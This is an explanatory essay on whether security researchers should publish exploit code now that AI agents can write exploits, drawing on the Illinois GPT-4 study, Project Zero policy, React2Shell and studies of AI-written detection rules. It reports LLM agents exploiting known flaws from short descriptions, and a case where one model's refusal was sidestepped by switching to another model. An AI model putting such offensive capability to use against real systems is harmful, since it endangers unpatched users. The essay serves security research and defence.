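# The case for publishing exploit details now that AI can write exploits

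## What can be published about a software flaw, and why AI reopened the dispute

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a software flaw that an attacker could use. The person who finds the flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Security researchers have argued over these choices for decades, most sharply over whether to publish exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the system should not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Defenders can test their systems with a published exploit, but attackers can use the same code to break in.

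Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became part of the dispute in April 2024, when four computer scientists in Illinois reported that an LLM could attack real software if given a short public description of the flaw. Some people took this as a reason to publish less. Others hold that researchers should keep releasing technical details and working exploits, because defenders depend on them and attackers gain less.

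### From private report to public exploit

Whoever finds a flaw usually starts by reporting it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, sends a detailed technical description and notice of a 90-day deadline for publication. Until a fix is out, the few people who know about the flaw may agree to keep it secret, which is called an embargo. The vendor then releases a patch and an advisory, a public notice that usually names the affected versions, the severity and the fix. Most flaws of any importance also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier with a short description. Later the finder may publish a technical write-up, sometimes with code. Anyone else, including attackers, can write an exploit at any point in this process.

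A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, a handbook from the disclosure coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats writing a patch, distributing it and deploying it as separate, successive steps. Some IT teams need as long as a month to patch even a critical flaw, according to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024). A flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on many systems is called a one-day flaw, and most of the dispute about exploit details concerns flaws of this kind.

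### How much detail to release

The least a researcher can publish is a notice that a flaw exists. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published one within a week of each private report, naming the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry in its *Reporting Transparency* list records only that the team reported something in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline expires on 28 January 2027. Willis (2025), announcing the policy for the team, called such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and promised to withhold anything that would materially help someone find the flaw.

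An advisory reveals more, because it typically gives the kind of flaw and the versions that contain it. The patch reveals more still, because a skilled reader can compare the code before and after, see which lines the vendor thought were wrong, and work back to the flaw. An explanation of the cause spares the reader that work.

The next level up is the proof of concept (PoC), code or input that shows a flaw can be triggered. People on both sides of the dispute use the term loosely. The mildest PoC only crashes the program, which proves that the flaw is real but lets an attacker do little more than interrupt the program. A full working exploit gives control of the target. Getting from a crash to control can be the hardest part, so the claim that "AI wrote a PoC" means little without knowing which kind. Anyday Security, which supplies AI-built exploits to defenders, reports in *"No Public PoC"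 Is Dead* (2026) that an AI model exploited more than 200 patched flaws, but that total includes everything from a reproducible crash upward. Some PoCs fall between these two. The Record (2021) reported that Project Zero's write-ups often came with PoC code that the team had deliberately weakened.

A researcher controls only some of these levels. In open-source software, the patch is public as soon as the maintainers post it, whether or not anyone publishes a write-up. Vendors of closed-source software ship only the compiled program, but an attacker can still find what changed by comparing the old and new program files, though this takes more skill and time. A vendor could fix the flaw without publishing an advisory, but CERT/CC advises against this because installing patches takes effort and administrators often put it off unless they have a good reason to act. Knowing that a flaw exists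 often persuades them, so a silent fix leaves more machines exposed to anyone who reads the patch.

The finder of a flaw can decline to explain its cause, but someone else can reconstruct it from the patch. The finder can effectively withhold only the code they wrote, whether a proof of concept that just causes a crash or a full exploit, and only until someone else writes an equivalent. The benefit of withholding the code therefore depends on how long that takes and who does it first.

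Researchers can also publish through vetted access, giving exploit details only to defenders whose identity they have checked. For example, Anyday Security lets anyone look up whether its AI system managed to exploit a given flaw, but only verified defenders can download the exploit code.

### Two meanings of "full disclosure"

In the strict sense, full disclosure means publishing every technical detail at once. SecurityFocus, a security information company, practised it around 2000. According to Government Technology, the company often posted exploits in its alerts while still trying to reach the vendor. Elias Levy, its chief technology officer, defended the policy by saying that nothing else worked on many vendors, who would dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody wrote an exploit for it.

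The looser and now more common view is that all the details should be published, but only after the vendor has had time to fix the flaw. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 is made public in full on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes without waiting for a patch. Project Zero added the 30 days in 2021, after companies complained that users had no time to update. The policy is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. But a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) also calls what happens after the 90 days "full disclosure", so a reader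 cannot tell from the phrase alone which position someone holds.

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes two extremes, telling everyone everything immediately and telling no one anything ever, and cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that neither is best for society. Hardly anyone in the AI debate defends either extreme. There is no count, but most people who defend publishing proof-of-concept exploits mean exploits for flaws that already have a fix. Levy argued that publication forces vendors to act, but that argument is much weaker once the vendor has released a patch, so the case for publishing an exploit after that has to rest on what defenders do with it.

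### The Illinois experiment

The experiment that brought AI into this dispute is now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite its numbers. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, including flaws in websites, Python packages and a tool for running software in isolated containers. Eight were rated "high" or "critical" in severity. The team rebuilt the vulnerable systems in a sandbox and had an AI agent attack them. An agent is a language model that operates tools in a loop, deciding on a step, taking it and reading the result. This one had a web browser, web search, a command line, a file editor and a code interpreter, and the program connecting them was 91 lines long.

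Given the CVE description, an agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. The same agent exploited none when it ran on GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-source models. Two standard scanning tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, although the team could not run them on several of the flaws. A flaw counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked. GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of all attempts, which at $3.52 a run came to about $8.80 per successful exploit. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

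When the researchers removed the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of them. Without a description, the agent tended to pick one type of attack and never try another.

The gap between 87% and 7% bore on disclosure because the security world had long treated CVE descriptions as safe to publish. A CVE description is a label with a sentence or two of explanation, and it often doesn't say how to carry out an attack. If that was enough to turn a model that almost always failed into one that usually succeeded, the harmful step might come much earlier than the release of exploit code, and even an ordinary advisory might reveal too much. But Fang and colleagues only compared results with and without a description. The dispute over publishing exploits is about how much a PoC adds to the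 description, which they did not test.

The researchers also had to decide how much of their own work to disclose. OpenAI, which saw the findings before publication, asked them not to release the prompts, the instructions that steered the agent. They left the prompts out of the public paper and offered them on request.

Daniel Kang, the assistant professor in the group, raised the possibility of publishing less detail about flaws but doubted that it would work, according to Maruccia's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* (the title misnames the flaws, since a zero-day is one with no fix yet). He thought it untenable to rely on security through obscurity, the hope that a system stays safe because attackers lack information about it, and recommended regular updates instead. He did favour restricting the models. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered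 that LLM agents can hack websites*, describes his "two-tiered" proposal of a limited model for the public and a less censored one for authorised developers. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), Kang said that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't do, and he told Axios that the point was the trend.

Security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in a blog post that same month that Fang and colleagues had overstated their result. The agent could search the web, and for most of the 15 flaws a search turned up public exploits or detailed instructions. He thought GPT-4 might have found and adapted other people's work, which is useful automation but falls far short of devising an attack from a description. Outsiders could not check because the prompts were not public. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology had a related doubt.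 He told Gregory (2024) that he saw such models as a co-pilot for hacking that still needed human instruction.

Kang acknowledged that GPT-4 had web access. Jackson reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities, Study Finds* that Kang replied that online information would not have been enough without an advanced model, and that by "autonomous" he meant that GPT-4 could plan an exploitation. The other nine models ran in the same framework and exploited none of the flaws, which gives him some support. But Fang and colleagues describe those models as much worse at using tools, and a model that cannot use a browser will fail whether it has to invent an exploit or copy one. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have remembered them, but it could still have looked them up.

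Rohlf's objection affects which publication looks dangerous, as well as how to read the score. If GPT-4 worked out the attack from the description, then the description enabled the attack, and withholding exploit code would have achieved little. But the published exploit was responsible if GPT-4 found it by using the description as a search term. The 2024 data are consistent with both explanations.

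### From descriptions to hints

Models have since become far more capable. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 Firefox security patches. By the summer of 2026, some open-source maintainers were worried about disclosures with much less detail than a CVE description.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes fixing a privately reported flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy posted the proposed fix publicly for review, and within about ten minutes requests matching the flaw were arriving at the maintainer's own website. Madhavapeddy had also pointed an AI agent at the affected code, telling it only the general type of problem to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused because Madhavapeddy was not in the company's vetted access programme. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model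 from another company, the agent had an exploit running against a local test server in under a minute.

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because automated scanners constantly send websites requests of this common type. The agent's success is stronger evidence, although the agent had more than a rumour to work from. It had the right code and knew what sort of mistake to look for, whereas Project Zero's notices give only a product and a date. Still, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who took the episode to mean that open-source embargoes may no longer be workable at this speed.

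Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Valsorda argues that confidentiality matters much less than it did because attackers can ask their own model to find the flaw without a hint. In the Illinois experiment, GPT-4 succeeded on one flaw in 15 under that condition. Valsorda adds that attackers probably now have the same bottleneck as defenders, which is working out which of a model's many reported flaws are real. A working public exploit shows both groups that a flaw is real.

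## The case for publishing: what defenders do with a working exploit

People who argue for publication say defenders test their own systems with a working exploit, write detection rules from it, read it to judge how urgent a patch is, and study it alongside other exploits to design general protections.

### Testing whether a system is still vulnerable

René Mayrhofer, a computer scientist at Johannes Kepler University Linz, argues for publishing exploits in the university's November 2019 post *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*. He takes coordinated disclosure of a flaw's details as settled and says researchers should "almost always" add a full working exploit, because it is the best available test of whether a particular bug is still open. A developer can use it to check that the patch works, that it has reached every user's system, and that later changes to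 the code have not brought the bug back.

A PoC that only crashes the program is a poorer test than a full exploit, because parts of a running system vary at random, which makes a crash hard to interpret. A full exploit already works around that randomness and can make the target do something unmistakable, such as write a line to a log.

Mayrhofer acknowledges that the test can only prove that a system is vulnerable. If the exploit fails, the bug may still be there, because another protection or a small difference between systems may have stopped that particular code. An administrator who wants to know whether a machine is safe still has to check that the patch is installed.

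A dispute in 2025 shows what happens when users have no such test. On 17 June Citrix disclosed a flaw, later nicknamed CitrixBleed 2, in NetScaler, a product that many companies use for remote logins. Citrix first described the flaw in general terms and then changed the description almost unnoticed, according to heise online's *CitrixBleed 2*. The security company watchTowr, which often publishes PoCs, at first withheld the technical details because many devices were still unpatched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share CitrixBleed 2 Detection Analysis After Initial Hold*. It published them after hearing that NetScaler users had received very little information about what an attack looked like. watchTowr's *How Much More Must We Bleed?* argues that this left users unable to tell whether to raise an alarm. The log-analysis company Splunk cites that write-up as a reference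 for its detection rules in *Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway CVE-2025-5777*, although the citation does not show how much the write-up contributed.

Because AI models report false flaws as well as real ones, defenders now also have to test which are real. In a later post, JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, Mayrhofer argues that an AI agent should deliver a working PoC with each report. If the bug is not real, the PoC will not trigger it, and the report can go no further. An agent that only describes bugs in text will overload the human reviewers.

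This is a good reason to write PoCs but a weaker reason to publish them, because a maintainer who receives a bug report can run a PoC that was sent privately. Publication helps only people downstream of the maintainer, such as a company that uses the software and is unsure whether the flaw affects it.

### From an exploit in a lab to a detection rule

Defenders also use detection rules, which are patterns that security software looks for in network traffic or system logs, to notice attacks on machines they have not patched yet. VulnCheck (2026), a company that supplies exploit data, says that one of its teams starts all its work with an exploit. The team runs exploits on targets it has built, uses them to create detection rules, and then tries to get past those rules.

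A detection engineer installs the vulnerable software on an isolated machine, turns on logging and runs the exploit. An attack on a web application leaves a request in the web server's log. If the attack succeeds, the server may also open a file or start a program that it normally would not, and the machine's own logs record that. The engineer then has to separate the traces that any attack on this flaw would leave from those specific to this exploit. An attack usually has to request the vulnerable page's address, for example, but the attacker can usually change the name of an uploaded file. A rule based on the traces common to all attacks on the flaw should fire when the engineer replays the exploit but not on ordinary traffic.

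An advisory rarely contains enough detail to write a detection rule. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, built a program called Encore that reads a PoC without running it and turns it into detection rules. They tried it on 45 known flaws. The resulting rules contained 136 specific values, such as page addresses and file names, only 5 of which appeared in the flaws' public CVE descriptions. The Illinois experiment left open how much a PoC adds to a description for an attacker, but for a defender writing a rule, it adds nearly all the specific values. A patch or a good technical write-up would also supply some of them.

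Attackers can write their own code, so a rule that recognised only the published exploit would be of limited use. The logs in this study came from different exploits than the ones Encore had read, and its rules still found 43 of the 45 attacks. But most of the rules only detect that someone has requested the vulnerable page. When Shoaib and colleagues sent 23,512 harmless requests to the test applications, rules of this type flagged 6,219 of the requests, so they are useful to an analyst searching logs but not as an automatic alarm. For 12 of the flaws, Encore could write a rule that matched the content of the attack or its effect on the server, and these rules raised no false alarms. It could not do this for more flaws partly because many of the logs recorded only the first line of each request.

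Defenders have also been slow to use what researchers publish. Of the 45 flaws, 37 received a rule in one of three major public collections. In 33 of those cases, a PoC was public before the rule, by a median of 22 days. This order fits the claim that rule writers work from PoCs, but it also means that attackers typically had working code for about three weeks before anyone relying on these collections had a rule. Companies that sell detection may have had private rules sooner.

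Defenders can also write rules from recordings of real attacks. The method in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) needs only a captured malicious request. Withholding exploits would therefore delay rule-writing until someone had recorded a real attack. Yamamoto and Katsurai had recordings for only 36 of their 281 flaws, and reconstructed the other 245 requests from public exploit code or advisories.

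Slight evidence suggests that a full exploit gives defenders better material than a PoC that only triggers the flaw. In *FORGE*, Shaikh (2026) had AI agents exploit known flaws to varying depths and write detection rules from the recorded activity. Rules based on deeper exploitation contained more details that matched the recording, 0.307 per recorded event against 0.175. The difference appeared only after Shaikh adjusted for the number of events, and the study did not measure whether the rules caught real attacks.

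### Whether AI can write the rules

McKee (2026), who directs vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that AI has removed the delay between a PoC and a detection rule. According to the essay, vendors can feed a PoC into a model and get rules "within seconds". On this view, AI strengthens the case for publishing because it helps defenders as well as attackers use an exploit faster. The essay gives no measurements of how good the rules are.

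Shoaib and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra the same PoCs as Encore, a description of the logs and a worked example. Each model had one attempt per flaw and no tools. Claude's rules detected 32 of the 45 attacks and GPT-6 Astra's detected 31. Both sets of rules also mistook 12 of 51 legitimate requests to GeoServer, a program for sharing maps, for attacks, so either set would have blocked almost a quarter of those requests if used to filter traffic. Errors like these support a worry among experienced detection engineers, reported in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), about "plausible sounding nonsense" from AI agents.

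A model writes much better detection rules if it can test them. Yamamoto and Katsurai used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and checked each draft rule against the attack and against harmless traffic, returning failures to the model for another try. The system detected 82% of the attacks with this loop, compared with 41% without it, and the loop version raised no false alarms on 281 samples of harmless traffic. They scored the rules on the same attacks used to write them, so the figures do not measure how well the rules would catch a variation. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a similar system that replays each draft against both malicious and harmless recordings. Such systems can use a PoC both to draft a rule and to test it.

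Amazon Web Services (AWS) already uses AI-written detection rules in production. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from public vulnerability-scanner templates, which include examples of malicious requests. Each rule must pass four automated checks and then a review by a security engineer. AWS reports that the system was far more productive than its human rule writers in late 2025, but it limited the number of flaws going in to avoid overwhelming the reviewers. The model's ratings of its own confidence did not help the reviewers, because they never fell below 0.7.

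The AWS team also tried ten flaws for which the model had only ordinary text, mostly CVE descriptions. Four of the resulting rules were usable. This is limited support for publishing exploits, because the sample is tiny and the most common reason for rejection was that no rule for web traffic could have caught the flaw.

In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten experts judged AI-written rules to be correct in form but only partly fit for use. Many were too general, and 12% contained logic errors. McKee's "seconds" is thus a fair estimate for a first draft, but a rule that a company can rely on takes longer. Before the main study, the team asked three practitioners what they needed to write a rule. All three stressed the CVE description, and two called PoCs essential.

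### Deciding what to patch first

No organisation can patch everything at once, and a severity score gives little information about how hard an attack is in practice. A proof-of-concept exploit can show how hard it is, because its code has to create whatever conditions the attack needs.

Security vendors had been urging website owners to patch PHP2Shell, a critical flaw in the programming language PHP, within minutes. Lucas Luitjes, a freelance developer, read the public proof-of-concept exploits to find out why mass attacks had not followed, and described what he found in *I want my Wednesday back* on 23 October 2026 (Luitjes, 2026). The best exploit he found worked only if several requests in a row reached the same worker process, one of the many copies of PHP that a web server runs side by side. The attacker also had to know exactly which build of PHP the site used, or try each possibility.

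These conditions are easy to meet on a test machine with no other visitors. A moderately busy website spreads constant traffic over many workers on several machines, so an attacker would have to guess. Luitjes estimated that there are about 50,000 combinations, each of which might need several attempts. That would take days and disrupt the site so much that its owner would probably notice. He also said that the reported attacks were only attempts, and that HoneyLabs, which was watching for them, had not yet seen one that could have worked.

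Luitjes warned that he does not develop exploits himself, that he may have missed something, and that he expected people and AI agents to find ways to reduce the number of attempts needed. He still advised everyone to patch as soon as possible. His analysis was less reassuring for small sites, since an attacker might get lucky against one with little traffic, no bot protection and near-default settings. In general, a better exploit may not need the conditions that one author's PoC requires, so a PoC that is hard to use is weaker evidence of safety than an easy one is of danger.

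In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (2 December 2026), Shubham Shah, a security researcher who co-founded Assetnote, suggests using such details to decide whether a flaw needs an emergency response. His two criteria are how likely the flaw is to lead to mass compromise and how easy it is to exploit. An attack might take one or two requests, for example, or an enormous amount of data and some luck. By these criteria, Log4Shell, React2Shell and WP2Shell were emergencies, while PHP2Shell could be patched in the ordinary way.

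Shah worries that repeated alarms will tire defenders and slow their response to a real emergency. The post does not argue for publishing exploits. But both criteria depend on technical details, which Shah notes that specialists understand but the security managers who have to respond often do not.

Defenders have also long used PoCs more crudely, treating the mere existence of one as a warning. Nucleus Security's *Public PoC Exploits are a Clear Signal for Defensive Action* still recommends this. The company, which sells vulnerability management software, ranks a flaw with a public PoC above one without, and describes cases in which attacks began within hours or days of a PoC's publication.

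As exploits become cheap, the existence of a proof of concept (PoC) is becoming a weaker sign of which flaws attackers will choose. Shaikh's agents triggered 409 of 603 known flaws at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw. They did about equally well on likely and unlikely targets, as rated by EPSS, a widely used forecast of which flaws attackers will exploit. The agents attacked small applications built for the purpose, which are easier targets than real systems. Even so, if almost any flaw can have a PoC for a few dollars, having one does little to set a flaw apart. Defenders can still learn as much about an attack from the code as before, but they have to find time to read it. VulnCheck's team reviewed roughly 20,000 exploits in 2025.

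### Learning from many exploits

Mayrhofer's other main argument in 2019 was that published exploits educate people who design operating systems and compilers. These designers can compare many exploits and look for what they have in common. If several depend on the same technique, a designer may be able to block that technique, which also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. If many exploits attack the same component, developers can isolate it from the rest of the system. Mayrhofer says that experts disagree fiercely about which of these protections are worth having, and that they could not have the debate without detailed PoCs.

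The benefit to defenders is hard to measure, and AI may be reducing it. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 post, points out that AI agents learned to write exploits from published papers, talks and competition write-ups. It also argues that these agents defeat protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because an agent can keep improving its exploit without getting tired. Protections that remove an attack technique should remain more effective.

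Learning can also wait more easily than the other uses. A compiler designer can learn as much from an exploit published a year after the patch, when few vulnerable systems remain, as from one published the next day. An administrator deciding what to patch this week cannot wait that long, so the case for publishing quickly depends on testing, detection and prioritising.

### Who loses most from secrecy

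Large organisations can write their own PoC when none is published, but most others cannot. Mayrhofer wrote in 2019 that he and many other developers who build and protect systems lacked the skills to turn even a detailed description of a bug into an exploit. Attacking and defending require different training, so someone can be good at securing a network and still be unable to write the exploit that would test whether it is secure.

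McKee argues that well-funded groups, particularly those working for governments, will write an exploit for any flaw valuable enough, whether or not researchers publish one. Secrecy then leaves the knowledge with those groups and the few defenders who can match them. McKee accepts that publication helps unskilled attackers, who run code they do not understand, but thinks an exploit that only skilled attackers have is the greater danger.

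Private sharing can be uneven, as it was with CitrixBleed 2. While watchTowr withheld the details from the public, it gave its customers and some industry bodies the means to test for the flaw. A small company that was neither a customer nor a member of one of those bodies had only the advisory.

Most of the people making this argument are not small defenders. Rapid7, watchTowr and VulnCheck all sell products or services that draw on knowledge of exploits. A small company without a security team is unlikely to run a PoC, and running one is risky, since Shoaib and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2.5% of PoC repositories on GitHub are malicious. Such a company benefits mainly when someone else turns the PoC into a scanner test, a detection rule or a readable explanation. Publication lets volunteers and small vendors do this work, as well as the firms that would get the details privately.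 The loss from limiting access to vetted defenders depends on how much of this work outsiders do, which no one appears to have measured.

Even people who write exploits disagree about when to share them. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 PoC developers. One publishes only after users have had a few months to patch, another holds back full exploits for a year or two, and a third gives his only to vendors and a national authority. One of the 16 had helped write a full exploit that ended up in the wrong hands. Several organisations were affected, and he later distanced himself from the work. McKee also concedes that "reckless disclosure can cause real harm" and calls for a middle ground, but doesn't say how long researchers should wait.

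## The case for holding details back, and the replies

People who want researchers to hold details back mostly accept that defenders can use a published exploit, but they object that attackers gain more from it. A defender who reads a published exploit still has to write a rule or install a patch, while an attacker can run the code against anyone who has not finished patching.

### The work a public exploit saves

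Writing a reliable exploit takes time and skill. If nobody publishes one, each attacker has to write their own, and some will fail or pick an easier target. Publication spares them that work. Unskilled attackers gain most, because they could not have written the code at all. Code also spreads faster than patches, since anyone can copy an exploit in seconds but each organisation has to test and install a patch on its own machines. Wade Baker, co-founder of the security research firm Cyentia Institute, says in Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good, says report* that once exploit code gets into hacking tools, finding and exploiting weaknesses becomes "faster and cheaper". McKee replies that well-funded groups will write their own exploits anyway, but this does not apply to other attackers.

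Some people who favour holding details back would also put less in the advisory. In TechRadar's *Vulnerability exploitation*, Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware warns that criminals search public alerts for clues and can now give them to AI models on their own computers, without the safeguards of commercial services. Geenens expects many attempts to fail but some to succeed when hundreds of attackers are trying, and thinks organisations will have minutes to patch instead of days. The article gives no measurements.

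Red Hat, which distributes Linux and other open-source software, defends the existing disclosure process on different grounds. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process built on people and trust. ("Vulnpocalypse" means the flood of flaws that AI is finding.) A Spanish version, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains that after a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real impact, write a dependable fix and advise the people who run the software. These specialists work in different organisations and have to trust one another, and faster AI cannot create that trust.

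Most of this work happens before a patch is released. But Red Hat also wants operators to have enough time to protect their users, which conflicts with publishing an exploit soon after the patch.

### The Kenna and Cyentia figures

The opposing case also has data, although it predates AI that can write exploits. Kenna Security, which sold vulnerability management software, commissioned Cyentia to study whether early exploits help defenders. The resulting report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), uses patching records from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets, and attack detections from the security company Fortinet and others. It covers almost 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code, counting PoCs, existed for 6.5% of them, attacks had been detected on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both.

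Cyentia first compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose code came out after it. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the code came out first, and those flaws also took slightly longer to fix and much longer to get a detection rule. In the table, the average time to fix comes from Kenna and the other figures come from SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*.

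| Measure | Exploit before patch | Exploit after patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix | 63 days | 53 days |
| Systems patched after 3 months | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Systems patched after 12 months | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Median wait for a detection rule | 27 days | 4 days |

Publication does not account for all of the 98 days. Cyentia counted from the release of the patch, so attacks look early when a vendor is slow to release one, whether or not a public exploit helped. The difference also grows with the length of the period studied, and Cyentia's previous volume put it at 47 days.

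Cyentia suspects that detection rules came faster in the patch-first group because disclosure was better coordinated. If so, the four-day wait is evidence for coordinating disclosure. It does not show that rule writers can work without PoCs, because exploit code became public in both groups.

These figures mostly support waiting for the patch, a rule that few people in the AI debate dispute. But the study also concludes that publishing exploits at all probably helps attackers more than defenders. The evidence for this is another comparison, among flaws that attackers were known to have used. About a third of these flaws had public exploit code, and they had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, spread across six times as many organisations.

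Some flaws attract more attention than others, which could explain much of that difference. An easy attack on popular software draws both researchers who write PoCs and criminals who want victims, so flaws with PoCs would be attacked more often even if the criminals never looked at the PoCs. Cyentia repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the ratio rose to nearly 30. The type of flaw is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but flaws of that type still vary greatly in how easy they are to exploit and how many machines have them.

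Comparing the same flaws before and after publication deals with this problem better. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* reported that detections rose five-fold after exploit code was published. But if the code also helps defenders write detection rules, some of the increase may be attacks that nobody could see before. Cyentia's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs. Are They MVPs Instead?* raised this possibility, and *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tried to test it. For 17% of the flaws, someone detected an attack on the first day a rule was in use, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all the activity. Cyentia concluded that faster rules would reveal little. But one day is about 0.14% of the two years in its chart, so a flaw that had been under steady attack since before the rule existed would give much the same result.

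The study therefore cannot separate the effect of publishing an exploit from the effect of the flaw's appeal to attackers. Its figures also come from a time when a person had to write each exploit, so a published exploit saved attackers more work than it would now.

### React2Shell

React2Shell, a more recent case from December 2025, was a flaw of the highest severity in React, a widely used library for building websites. It let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Davidson, who found the flaw, reported it to React's developer, Meta, on 29 November (Davidson, 2025, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*). On 3 December the React team and Vercel, the company behind the React-based framework Next.js, released a patch and an advisory. Davidson withheld the original PoCs to give people time to patch, but someone else's working PoC was circulating about 30 hours later. Davidson published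 the originals several hours after that.

Attackers soon broke into networks. On 12 December, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) reported that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted more than 50 compromised organisations. Kapko's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* later gave Unit 42's total as more than 60. Unit 42 (2025) described what intruders did after getting in, including installing backdoors. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) described a Japanese case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short time and a website was defaced.

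Public code probably contributed to this. Amazon Web Services, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*, said that the PoCs let less skilled attackers take part, and that even failed attempts filled the logs with noise that could hide more serious attacks. According to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, early attackers used databases that collect advisories and exploits. But the victim counts do not separate break-ins before the first working PoC from those after it. JPCERT/CC also describes the flaw as easy to exploit, so many attackers might have managed without public code.

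Fake PoCs caused a different kind of harm. They worked only if a website's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which the real attack did not require. An administrator who tried one on an ordinary site would see it fail and might conclude that the site was safe. Davidson warned of this on 4 December, after news articles and some vulnerability databases had referred to the fakes.

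Baines, in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, calls the first wave "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits". Baines' company, VulnCheck, reviewed the exploits by hand, and by noon on 10 December it had approved 128 and blocked 127. Most of the approved exploits attracted little interest, with 93 having at most one "star", the mark GitHub users give to projects they like. Baines singled out one that added a backdoor that runs only in memory, leaving no file to find. Baines expected attackers to copy it, as they had copied similar code for an earlier flaw.

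Both sides can cite this episode. A rush to publish produced the fakes that defenders had to sort through. But the fakes spread while the real exploit was secret, and Baines says the first working PoC replaced the noise with genuine exploit development. Withholding the real code for a day left administrators with tests that could mislead them.

### Waiting after the patch

The simplest compromise is to publish the exploit some time after the patch. In 2021 Cyentia recommended longer waits and praised Project Zero for adding 30 days. But Cyentia's own figures suggest that 30 days is too short for many users, since only about half of systems had the patch after three months. No single period seems to suit all software either. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP.

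The patch date can also be a poor point at which to start the waiting period. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the original developer has a fix but the makers of products containing that code have not yet passed it on. Part of the waiting period then runs out before users of those products have anything to install.

People who favour publishing reply that waiting no longer keeps the details from attackers. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, describes a flaw in Fastjson, a Java library. Researchers mentioned the flaw publicly before releasing the technical details, and that was enough for others to start looking for it and building exploits. Madhavapeddy had a similar experience after posting a fix for cohttp.

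Project Zero accepted this argument on 13 November 2026 and dropped its 30-day wait. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the wait may only create "a false sense of secrecy". The team now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

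The change can delay publication. Under the old policy, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, but they now stay private until day 90. With the 60-day limit, they will come out 13 days after the patch, and with the 30-day limit, 17 days before it. Users will therefore have time to install a patch before the details come out only if the vendor releases it quickly.

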